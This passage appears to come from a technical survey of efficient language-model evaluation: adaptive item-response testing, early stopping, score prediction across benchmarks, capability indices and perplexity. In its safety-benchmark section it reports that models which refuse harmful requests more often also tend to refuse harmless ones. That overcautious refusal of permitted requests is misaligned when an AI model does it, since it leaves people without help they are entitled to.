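The two rankings differ because accuracy counts every right answer equally, while ability estimates give some items more weight. In the standard model with difficulty and discrimination, if all models answer the same items, ranking them by ability is the same as ranking them by the total discrimination of the items they get right. Suppose five items have a discrimination of 2 and five have 0.5. A model that solves only the first five and one that solves only the last five both score 50%, but their weighted totals are 10 and 2.5. ATLAS's guessing term also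 gives less credit for right answers that were probably lucky. Two models in the study both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a common-sense test, but had abilities of 1.2 and 0.6 because the first did better on harder, more discriminating items.

Some of the reordering reflects finer measurement. Li and colleagues split each benchmark in half at random and compared the rankings from the two halves. On WinoGrande, the rank correlation was 0.943 when models were ranked by accuracy and 0.981 when they were ranked by ability. Ability rankings also agreed better across related tests. Between GSM8K and MMLU's elementary mathematics questions, the correlation was 0.738 for ability and 0.504 for accuracy.

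But on HellaSwag, accuracy rankings were already almost perfectly stable, with a correlation of 0.994 between halves, and using ability raised this only to 0.996. Noise in accuracy therefore can't explain why so many models changed rank there. Ability differs from accuracy because it gives more weight to questions that strong models tend to get right and weak models tend to get wrong. Accuracy is the better measure for a company that cares equally about every type of question in a benchmark, because an unusual skill may have little effect on a model's ability score.

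### Graded answers

These methods need right-or-wrong answers, but evaluators often score summaries and translations on a scale. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to scores between 0 and 1. The item response formula then predicts the average score μ instead of the chance of a right answer, and actual scores vary around μ with variance kμ(1 − μ), where the constant k measures how noisy the scoring is. The information is approximately μ(1 − μ) / k, so the loop still favors items with a predicted score near 0.5.

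They also changed the stopping rule to suit a ranking. The test stops once it has separated every pair of neighboring models with 95% confidence, which requires a 97.5% probability that one is better. If two abilities differ by 0.4 and each has a standard error of 0.2, that probability is 92%, so testing continues. Doubling the information on both models raises it to 97.7%. The next item goes to whichever model in an unresolved pair is expected to give the greatest reduction in uncertainty for the price. Pairs still unresolved at the budget limit can be reported as ties.

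In tests on groups of four models, the method used 2% of the items and reached a Kendall's tau of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for random sampling with the same number of items. Its confident decisions were right 99% of the time, so most of the misordered pairs were probably ones it had left undecided. Balkır and colleagues ran 21 models at four temperatures to calibrate the method, and it takes about 70 evaluations to save as much work as the calibration required.

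### Safety tests

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks, where a "right" answer is a safe one. On the benchmarks where the ranking of ten held-out models could reach a correlation above 0.90 with the ranking from all items, it did so with at most a fifth of the items. On AIR-Bench 2024, it took 0.1%, or about six of 5,694. Six items can separate very safe models from very unsafe ones, but a correlation of 0.90 doesn't guarantee that similar models are in the right order.

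They also argue that ability estimates separate models whose scores have reached the ceiling. On one benchmark, models scoring 95.7% and 99.9% differed by nearly five units of ability. Much of that gap comes from the scale, because taking the logit of the two scores would put them 3.8 units apart without adding any evidence. The difference between models near the ceiling still depends on a few failures.

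*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) covered eight benchmarks and up to 192 models. On several individual benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items were enough to recover the full score. But a single safety ability across all the benchmarks explained only 47% of the variation in models' results, while three abilities explained 77%. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, so a high score on one benchmark often went with a low score on another. An adaptive test that assumed a single ability could miss this tradeoff.

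### Can the item bank be trusted?

Exams for people usually have many more test-takers than questions, while benchmarks often have thousands of items and only a few dozen models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects the estimates. They used item values and ability distributions from six benchmarks to simulate results for which the true values were known, then tried to recover those values with four estimation tools under 18,000 conditions.

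Classical tools could become impractical on large benchmarks. Tools that could handle the size sometimes gave unreliable item values and rankings when there were few models or when abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Abilities may not follow a bell curve in practice, since a leaderboard may contain a cluster of strong commercial models and another of small open ones.

The objection is especially serious for adaptive tests. A prediction that averages over thousands of items can still be accurate because many of the errors in individual item values cancel, but an adaptive test selects the items with the highest estimated discriminations, which are also the most likely to be overestimates. Spagliardi and colleagues' study is vulnerable to this because their SafetyBench data covered 11,435 items but only 29 models, and they set aside ten of those for testing, which left 19 for calibration.

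Later and earlier studies offer partial answers:

- Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added assumptions that pull extreme estimates back towards ordinary values. They fitted the items on half the models, chose the 25 with the highest discriminations, and refitted them on the other half. On the safety benchmark HarmBench, these items kept only 38% of their discrimination without the added assumptions and 76% with them.
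- ATLAS uses thousands of models and calibrates the items in smaller groups, which it then places on a common scale. Its developers also checked how well the formula fits the data and found the fit acceptable or good on all five benchmarks. Few evaluators have results from so many models.
- Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, proposed a neural network for the estimation, partly because abilities don't always follow a bell curve. Jiang and colleagues included a tool of this type in their tests.
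- Balkır and colleagues estimate only a difficulty for each item and use one noise value for the whole dataset, which requires less data. The price is that the test can't favor more discriminating items.

### What an adaptive test costs in practice

An adaptive test can't choose the next item until the model has answered the previous one. A fixed test of 50 agent tasks that take an hour each can run in parallel and finish in an hour, while an adaptive one would take 50 hours. Choosing five tasks at a time would cut this to ten hours but would make the targeting less precise.

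Models also get different questions. In ATLAS, two models' tests shared only 11 to 23% of their items on average, so an evaluator can't cancel item noise by comparing the models question by question. Ling and colleagues recommend logging each test's complete path so that others can reproduce it.

The item bank also gets out of date. If no source model solved a group of items, the calibration gives them all the same maximum difficulty. A stronger new model will quickly reach these items, but the bank doesn't distinguish the harder ones from the easier ones. ATLAS's developers tested a milder case on the science test ARC by calibrating the bank with models released before May 2024 and testing it on later ones. Errors were larger than with a random split, rising from 0.084 to 0.126 for ability and from 3.2 to 4.4 points for predicted accuracy.

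### The trouble with stopping at the first significant result

An evaluator can also save money by stopping a test with randomly chosen items early, but stopping at the first significant difference makes false alarms more likely. Suppose two models are equally good and the evaluator tests for a difference at the 5% level. A single check at the end gives a false alarm 5% of the time. With evenly spaced checks under this stopping rule, the risk is about 14% for five checks, 25% for 20 and 37% for 100. One model's lead rises and falls by chance, and each extra check is another chance to stop when the lead happens to look large.

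The simplest remedy is to plan a few checks and make each one stricter. Five checks at the 1% level keep the total risk of a false alarm at or below 5%. "Anytime-valid" methods allow a check after every item, and they can be understood as a bet. The evaluator starts with $1 and bets 20% of the current total on model A for each item that only one of the two models gets right. The total is multiplied by 1.2 if A wins the item and by 0.8 if B wins. If the models are equally good, the bet makes no profit on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore stop and declare A better as soon as the total reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

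If A wins 70% of the items on which the models disagree, it takes about 49 of those items to reach $20. If A wins only 55%, it takes about 600, even with the best fixed bet, which is 10% of the money. If the models disagree on a fifth of all items, the test has to run about 245 items in the first case and 3,000 in the second. Comparing close models may therefore take almost the full benchmark, or more items than it has.

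Stopping at a target precision, as ATLAS does, is less risky because the decision to stop doesn't depend on one model being ahead. Balkır and colleagues stop when one model has a clear lead, and they use the same confidence threshold at every check. Their confident decisions were 99% accurate, which suggests that this did little harm in their tests, but accuracy may be lower for models that are closer in performance.

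### Flash-HELM and Bayesian stopping

Flash-HELM, a method by Perlitz and colleagues, first tests every model on a small sample, then gives more items to the models near the top, where exact ranks matter most. For example, 30 models might answer 100 items each, the best ten continue to 1,000, and the best three to 10,000. That takes 39,000 answers instead of 300,000. The cutoffs need a margin, because a score on 100 items has a standard error of nearly 5 points and a good model may do badly on its first items. Scores for the eliminated models remain rough. Ling and colleagues class Flash-HELM as a stopping method that uses ordinary random samples and plain averages.

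*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that needs no item bank. As results arrive, optstop calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true score with a stated probability under its statistical model. It uses a 97% interval by default, and in the published tests it stopped testing when that interval was less than 5 points wide. A fallback rule ends the test when the interval has almost stopped shrinking.

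In nine tests with about 200 items and ten runs per item, optstop would have saved 57 to 97% of the runs. The final score changed by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. The ten-run baseline makes the savings look larger, since running each item once would save 90% without any stopping rule.

The tool may also stop before it reaches the requested precision. In one test, GPT-4o scored around 50% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. At that score, a 97% interval 5 points wide would require about 1,900 different questions, so the fallback rule probably ended the test. The evaluator should report the final interval as well as the target.

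A test that stops early can miss rare successes. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task once in 200 attempts will probably fail the first 50, and the interval around its estimated success rate will look narrow. When the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop delays the stop by multiplying the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target.

### How many agent tasks does a decision need?

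People evaluating agents often need to know only which of two systems is better. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed finished test records in many orders to see how soon a partial run would support the full benchmark's conclusion. Huang drew repeated random samples from the tasks run so far and accepted a result only if at least 95% of the samples agreed. Otherwise, the comparison was left unresolved.

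A partial run counted as sufficient if it gave wrong verdicts in at most 5% of cases in each direction, covered every group of tasks (for example, every software project), and left at most 25% of comparisons unresolved. The table shows the share of tasks needed to meet these criteria for each size of lead the evaluator required.

| Benchmark | Pairs of agents | Any lead | Lead over 5 points | Lead over 10 points |
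|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps through code) | 153 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 6 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 78 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite (300 repair tasks) | 276 | not by 95% | 55% | 35% |

On SWE-bench Lite, 27% of comparisons were still unresolved with 95% of the tasks done. Close scores help explain this. Of the 276 pairs, 77 were within 5 points of each other, and a lead of one task out of 300 can disappear in the last few tasks.

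On SWE-bench Verified, a quarter of the tasks was enough to keep wrong verdicts rare, but 94% of comparisons were still unresolved. The coverage rule is a more likely cause than close scores, since 54 of the 78 pairs were more than 10 points apart. Under that rule, a project with only one task can delay every verdict until that task has run. On SWE-bench Lite, when the rule required one fewer task per project, 75% of the tasks were enough to detect any lead. An evaluator running a new test could avoid some of this delay by starting with tasks from the smallest projects.

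Starting with the cheapest tasks is worse. On τ-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks accounted for only 11.5% of the cost but never covered all three service areas properly. When a verdict was required, this method missed both leads over 10 points.

An adaptive test might need fewer tasks, but its item bank would have to account for the harness, the software around the model. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab points out that an agent's estimated ability partly reflects the harness, so a bank calibrated with one harness may not suit another. With any method, readers need more than the percentage of tasks completed to judge the result. *ParEvalLayer* (2026) proposes that a report on a partial run also state the required lead, the task groups the run had to cover, the accepted risk of a wrong verdict and the share of comparisons that may remain unresolved.

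## Can scores on a few benchmarks predict the rest?

Even a shortened benchmark costs money to run, so an evaluator could save more by skipping some benchmarks entirely and estimating a model's scores on them from its scores on others. This should work to the extent that models that do well on one benchmark also do well on most others.

### Filling in a table by hand

Prediction starts from a table of known scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Most cells are empty because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. Here is a small invented example.

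| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 70 | 65 | ? |
| C | 50 | ? | 65 |
| D | ? | 20 | 60 |

Suppose all the scores depend on a single hidden factor, overall strength, and each benchmark's scores change with it at their own rate. B is 10 points below A in mathematics and 15 below in coding, so coding scores change 1.5 times as much as mathematics scores. C is 30 points below A in mathematics and 15 below in knowledge, so knowledge scores change half as much as mathematics scores. B's knowledge score should then be 5 points below A's, or 75, and C's coding score should be 45 points below A's, or 35. D is 60 points below A in coding and 20 below in knowledge, and both gaps imply a mathematics score of 40.

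Real scores never fit this neatly, so software looks for the values that come closest to reproducing all the known scores. It can also give each model a second hidden number, such as one for how much it leans towards coding. Statisticians call this low-rank matrix completion, where the rank is the number of hidden numbers per model. Online shops use it to guess how a customer would rate a film.

### BenchPress

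Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) applied the idea to 84 models and 133 benchmarks in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected scores from developers' announcements, technical reports and public leaderboards, and kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. The resulting 2,604 scores fill 23.3% of the table of models and benchmarks.

Their method, BenchPress, takes the logit of each percentage score and rescales every benchmark to the same average and spread. It then fits

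rescaled score = overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The offsets measure how far the model's and the benchmark's averages lie from the overall average. Each model has two hidden numbers, u₁ and u₂, and each benchmark has v₁ and v₂. The software holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed while it solves for the models' numbers, then does the reverse, and repeats until the values settle. As in ridge regression, a penalty discourages large values. BenchPress averages the results from ten random starting points and converts the averages back to ordinary scores.

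To test BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the table. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for guessing each benchmark's average. On an August 2026 update with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points. GPT-5.5 did about as well as BenchPress when given the scores of five similar models without any names. With the names, GPT-5.5's error fell to 3.5 points, possibly because it had memorized published results.

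Two findings suggest that two factors are enough. Predictions of hidden scores were most accurate with two factors, and two factors explained 91 to 98% of the variation in parts of the table with no missing scores. But those parts are small, ranging from 42 models on four benchmarks to six models on 13. With only six models, two factors would explain at least 40% of the variation in any table, even one of random numbers.

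*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) analyzed larger tables and found that two factors explained 90% of the variation across MMLU's 57 subjects, but eight were needed for a table of 118 models and 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards. Two may be the most factors BenchPress can estimate from its sparse table, even if more exist. BenchPress also uses each model's average score, so it describes each model with three numbers.

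### Five benchmarks instead of 133

Zeng and Papailiopoulos then looked for a few benchmarks whose scores would predict a model's scores on the rest. They started with none and repeatedly added the benchmark that most reduced the median prediction error.

| Candidates | Five benchmarks chosen | Median error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any benchmark | GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces rating, MMLU-Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.93 |
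| Cheap benchmarks only | GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, MATH-500, AIME 2026 | 4.55 |

These errors are too low for two reasons. Zeng and Papailiopoulos counted the scores on the five chosen benchmarks as predictions with zero error, and these scores can make up to 16% of all the scores. They also used the same table to choose the benchmarks and to measure the error, and they warn that the choice may not carry over to other tables.

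Smola tested the choice of benchmarks on models that had not been used to make it, with a simpler predictor and an earlier BenchPress table of 83 models and 49 benchmarks. The correlations in that table implied that the best five benchmarks would explain 76% of the variation in the other scores. But on the held-out models, the predictions were slightly worse than guessing each benchmark's average, and no way of choosing benchmarks was significantly better than picking them at random. The method worked well on MMLU, where the table had no gaps. Five well-chosen subjects explained 92% of the variation in the rest, though five random ones explained 89%.

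Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a more realistic test on 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. They predicted each model's scores using only the scores of older models and a few of its own, chosen at random. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

The known scores again count as zero errors, which exaggerates the improvement. Grok 3 Beta had 21 scores in the table. With ten of them known, ten of the 21 errors are zero, so the reported median of 0.5 points is just the smallest of the 11 real errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 79 scores, so the zeros matter much less, and its median error was 7.0 points with five known scores and 5.7 with ten. For a typical model in this test, with 34 scores, leaving out the zeros would probably raise the error with five known scores from about 5 points to about 6.

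### How good is an error of 4.6 points?

BenchPress's median error is more than half the size of the six-point rise in the best SWE-bench Verified score before OpenAI dropped the test. A range that contains the true score 90% of the time typically spans 27 points.

Running a small random sample of a benchmark's questions can be as accurate as predicting the score from other benchmarks. For a model with 70% accuracy, a sample of about 45 questions also has a median error of 4.6 points. At 8 cents per answer, that sample costs less than $4, so there is little reason to predict a score on a test like MMLU-Pro. Prediction is more useful for an agent benchmark with 50 expensive tasks, because a sample of 45 would be nearly the whole test.

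Zeng and Papailiopoulos also report that BenchPress preserves 92.1% of rankings between pairs of models whose true scores on the same benchmark are at least five points apart. This excludes the closest 23% of pairs, and the figure drops to 83.8% when they are included. Both percentages are medians across benchmarks, but if we treat them as shares of all pairs, BenchPress would order roughly 56% of the close pairs correctly, which is hardly better than chance.

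The 92.1% also depends on knowing half of each model's scores. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos used only five benchmarks, chosen to preserve rankings, accuracy on pairs at least five points apart was 86.3%. Identifying the leaders is harder still, and with half the scores known, the predicted top tenth of a benchmark's ranking typically contained 72.4% of the models that belonged there. BenchPress can therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but someone choosing between two leading models would have to run the test.

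### Which predictions to trust

BenchPress estimates how far off each prediction will be, using a small neural network trained on past errors. The network's inputs are how much other prediction methods disagree, how many scores are available for the model and the benchmark, how closely the most similar model and benchmark match them, and how widely models' scores on the benchmark vary.

The expected error then sets the width of an interval around the prediction. For each earlier prediction, the software divides the actual error by the expected error, then finds the value that 90% of these ratios fall below. If that value is 3 and the expected error for a new prediction is 2 points, the interval extends 6 points on either side.

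For the fifth of predictions with the highest estimated reliability, the median error was only 1.83 points. Some of these predictions may be of little use for comparing models, because scores are easiest to predict on benchmarks where all models score about the same. Predictions are also less accurate for models unlike any other in the table, which are the models most worth testing.

### Surprises, mixed sources and missing scores

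If model B in the invented table scored 45 on the knowledge test because its developer had neglected that subject, the prediction would still be 75. A prediction would probably also have missed Claude Fable 5's low score on GardenBench's cipher tests, where the model kept adding text to its answers. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that running a benchmark can show where a model fails and whether it may have seen the test data. A developer who runs only the tests whose predicted scores are uncertain can still miss a fault that doesn't show in the model's other scores.

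The scores in the table also come from tests with different prompts, tools and reasoning settings. About four fifths are from model developers' publications, which often include scores for rivals' models. BenchPress therefore predicts the score someone would likely publish, which may differ from the result of a controlled test.

Some cells may be empty because developers left out benchmarks on which their model did badly, in which case predictions for the missing scores will tend to be too high. Checking the predictions against hidden published scores can't reveal this bias, because the check doesn't include unpublished scores. Smola's method assumes that scores are missing at random, which he considers unlikely, since a model's age, developer and popularity all affect which benchmarks it is run on.

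### Using the answers as well as the scores

*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) predicts missing scores using models' stored answers, which a table of scores leaves out. The method converts each question and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It counts two models as similar if they give similar answers to similar questions, even if they have never answered the same one. It then places the models on an eight-dimensional map according to these similarities and predicts a missing score from the five nearest models with a known score.

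The table compares this with a completion method like BenchPress's. Helm and colleagues removed about half of the scores and calculated the rest from only half of each task's questions. The figures are mean errors in percentage points, so they can't be compared directly with BenchPress's medians.

| Collection | Models | Scores only | Stored answers | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, 18 tasks | 10 | 13.9 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
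| HELM, 18 tasks | 93 | 10.5 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| Every Eval Ever, 16 tasks | 10 | 10.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Every Eval Ever, 16 tasks | 45 | 9.6 | 7.0 | 6.9 |

On HELM, the stored answers helped mainly when the table had few models. With all 93 models, even the combined method's small advantage over using scores alone wasn't statistically significant.

Stored answers can also make a very short test more useful. With one question per task on HELM, the plain score had a mean error of 29.2 points, compared with 13.7 for the map. With eight questions, the plain score had the smaller error (9.2 against 10.9), and combining the two lowered it to 7.3. But most large public leaderboards publish only scores, not answers. Helm and colleagues also removed data at random, so they didn't test what happens when developers withhold their worst results.

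### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index reduces a model's results to one number. It uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and builds on the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, such that

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

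This is the item response formula with whole benchmarks in place of single items, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should gain 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 20 on WeirdML.

The index can compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and a new model scores 50% on a hard one. A third model scores 80% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. If both slopes are 0.1, the third model is 13.9 index points above the easy test's difficulty and 13.9 below the hard test's. The new model is therefore 27.7 points ahead of the old one. In practice, many such links determine all the values together.

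Epoch AI first adjusts scores for random guessing and, when it knows the error rate, for errors in the benchmark. It includes only models with at least four adjusted scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes are poor measures of exact ability. The fit gives each model a 90% interval. Epoch AI then sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The index's units depend partly on the formula. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares them to IQ points and argues that equal steps needn't represent equal gains in ability. A single number also can't show a model's particular strengths, so two models with the same index value may differ considerably at real work.

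### What does the common factor measure?

Scores on very different tests tend to rise together. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. This could mean that models have a general ability, that developers improve many skills at once, or that the tests overlap.

Some tests overlap, such as the several sets of mathematics contest problems in BenchPress's table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that 127 of 132 benchmarks had a correlation of at least 0.85, positive or negative, with some other benchmark. This is weaker evidence of redundancy than it may seem, because some pairs had only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated tests would reach such a correlation about 7% of the time, and keeping the best match among many candidates makes a chance match more likely.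 Overlap within a subject also can't fully explain BenchPress's accuracy, because removing all benchmarks in the same category had no significant effect on its errors.

Correlations between benchmarks also depend on the range of models compared. Suppose mathematics and coding ability are unrelated among models of the same age, but newer models are better at both. If age accounts for 80% of the variation in each ability, the two will have a correlation of 0.8 across all models. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises its correlations in this way. The common factor may therefore be least useful for comparing the newest models with one another.

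Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one factor explained about half the variation in the data behind the index. A second, borderline significant factor was associated with good results on agent tasks and poor results on vision and mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. Four of the top five models on BenchPress's second factor are also versions of Claude, although that factor contrasts a different mix of benchmarks.

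Epoch AI contrasts two explanations. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability drives all the scores. In the "contingent" one, developers work on each skill separately but improve them all because customers want them all. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't produce exceptional results in advanced mathematics. An unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for would be a better test, but outsiders rarely know what the training covered.

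Skipping tests is safer if one ability drives the scores, because predictions should then also work for new kinds of task. If the scores rise together only because developers train for all of them, a prediction could fail whenever a developer changes its priorities.

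## Can a model's prediction of unseen text replace a test?

Every method so far needs questions and some way to mark the answers. A simpler test, which needs neither, is to measure how well a model predicts each token in text it has never seen. Models can make these predictions because in pretraining, the first stage of training, they learn to predict the next token across a huge amount of text.

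The measure starts from the model's surprise at a token:

surprise = −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

A token that the model considered certain has a surprise of 0, one with a probability of 50% has 0.69, and one with 1% has 4.61. The average over all tokens is the model's loss, also known as log-perplexity, and

perplexity = exp(loss)

Suppose a text continues "length of ten inches", and the model gives these four tokens probabilities of 90%, 50%, 2% and 25%. The surprises are 0.11, 0.69, 3.91 and 1.39. Their average, the loss, is 1.52, which gives a perplexity of 4.6. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens. Nearly two thirds of the total surprise comes from the word "ten".

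### Tokens of different lengths

Developers divide text into tokens in different ways, and a long token is harder to predict than a short one because it contains more text. To compare two models fairly, an evaluator has to divide by the length of the text in bytes (an English letter takes up one byte):

bits per byte = loss / (0.693 × average bytes per token)

The 0.693 is ln 2, which converts natural logarithms to bits.

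| Model | Loss per token | Perplexity | Bytes per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 7.4 | 4 | 0.72 |
| Second | 2.4 | 11.0 | 5 | 0.69 |

The second model predicts the text better, although its perplexity is higher. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their loss per token look lower. If an OpenAI model had a loss of 0.80 per 4-byte token, an equally good predictor with 3-byte tokens would have a loss of 0.60 per token.

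### Why evaluators like it

A prediction test can use any new text, including this morning's news, and nobody has to write or check an answer key. The model reads the text once and writes nothing, so the test takes far less compute than one that requires long answers.

Loss also shows progress that a pass-or-fail mark misses. If training raises the probability of a right answer from 1% to 10%, the model still usually gets the question wrong, but the loss on that answer falls from 4.6 to 2.3. And every token provides a measurement. If the loss per token has a standard deviation of 2, the average over 100,000 independent tokens has a standard error of 0.006. The real error is larger because tokens from the same document aren't independent.

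Measuring prediction also has a theoretical appeal, because a good predictor is a good compressor. A token with probability p can be stored in as little as −log₂ p bits. At 0.69 bits per byte, a text shrinks to less than 9% of its original size. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most techniques in modern AI draw on intelligence that comes from training such a compressor.

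### Does it track benchmark scores?

Yuzhen Huang and colleagues made the best-known case that predicting unseen text can replace a test in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024). They compared about 30 public models on 12 benchmarks and found that average scores rose almost in a straight line as compression improved. The correlation between scores and bits per character, which fall as compression improves, was about −0.95. The models varied widely in strength, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

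Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models on the same data, split into tokens the same way. Models with equal loss did about equally well on tests, even if they differed in size and amount of training text. On some tasks, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain level. A steady fall in loss therefore may not help predict when a new ability will appear.

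These studies looked at models straight after pretraining, known as base models. Developers now train them much further, mainly with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training software reinforces whatever led to success. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested whether the loss of the base model still predicts how good the finished model is. The test covered 19 downloadable reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and used text newer than all of them. Ivanov adjusted the loss for differences in tokens and fitted

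Epoch Capabilities Index = constant + b₁ × loss of the base model + b₂ × release date

The formula explained 90% of the variation in the index, but that includes the release date's contribution, and Ivanov doesn't report how well the formula predicts models left out of the fit. For a given loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). Two models released 18 months apart, with equally good base models, would therefore differ by about 10 points, which is half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

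### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 on code from the company's own software that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the right token therefore rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

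METR, a group that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast (Cotra and Denain, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). With only 13 models, the ratio is uncertain, ranging from about four to ten depending on how one fits the trend (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

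The forum user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The steep part of the curve would then reflect delayed improvements arriving together, and the curve should flatten again. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and the two explanations lead to quite different forecasts of when that will happen. A model at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in less than five months at the recent rate, but in about a year at the average rate since GPT-3.5, which is roughly 0.06 a year.

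Part of the curve's shape could also come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 5% longer on this code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per token would be 0.86 per old token, and the flat early part of the curve would hide a real improvement. This wouldn't explain the drop in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had little unseen text.

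### Ability that the loss doesn't show

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes finished models capable. The table gives Kaplan's examples, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), with each model's score on a capability index Anthropic uses.

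| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. (Anthropic measures loss on its own code, so one can't compare its figures with OpenAI's.)

A gap of 22 points is large. If this index uses the same scale as Epoch AI's, as its value of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests, Epoch AI's formula predicts that GPT-4o would score about 2% on ARC-AGI and o3 would score 68%. Ranking the models by loss would also have wrongly put GPT-4.5 above o3, because GPT-4.5 predicts text better but scores 12 points lower.

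Predicting text gives a model no chance to reason first. If an optics textbook says that a lens has a focal length of 35.2 inches under water, the model has to assign a probability to that number immediately. Its score doesn't reflect whether it could work out the number with 2,000 tokens of reasoning or a calculator. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says such reasoning doesn't reduce perplexity.

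In 2026 the two kinds of measure diverged in the opposite direction. OpenAI's loss fell much faster, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's sped up to match. Techkoll reports that three METR researchers suggest models also differ in how well they use the tokens they write. On this view, scores rose until 2025 mostly because models learned to reason at length, and later because their base models improved, but the overall pace stayed similar. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, which is hard to test without a separate measure of how well a model uses its reasoning. Alternatively, the indices' scales may be uneven and hide a speed-up.

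### Which text, and who can run the test

OpenAI used its own code as the unseen text, but recent models may have improved more on code than on other text because developers have put more effort into coding. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that this distorts the curve. Ivanov's results are reassuring, because loss on web pages, on code and on a mixture of other text correlated strongly, and the choice made little difference to the conclusions. Each of these collections combined three sets of text, though, and the single sets didn't always agree as closely, so a short text of one kind is riskier than a broad mixture.

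Most tokens in any text are also easy or unimportant. Suppose only one token in 100 requires real reasoning, and a new model cuts the loss on those tokens from 3 to 1.5. Its average loss falls by 0.015, and a slight improvement in predicting punctuation could lower it as much.

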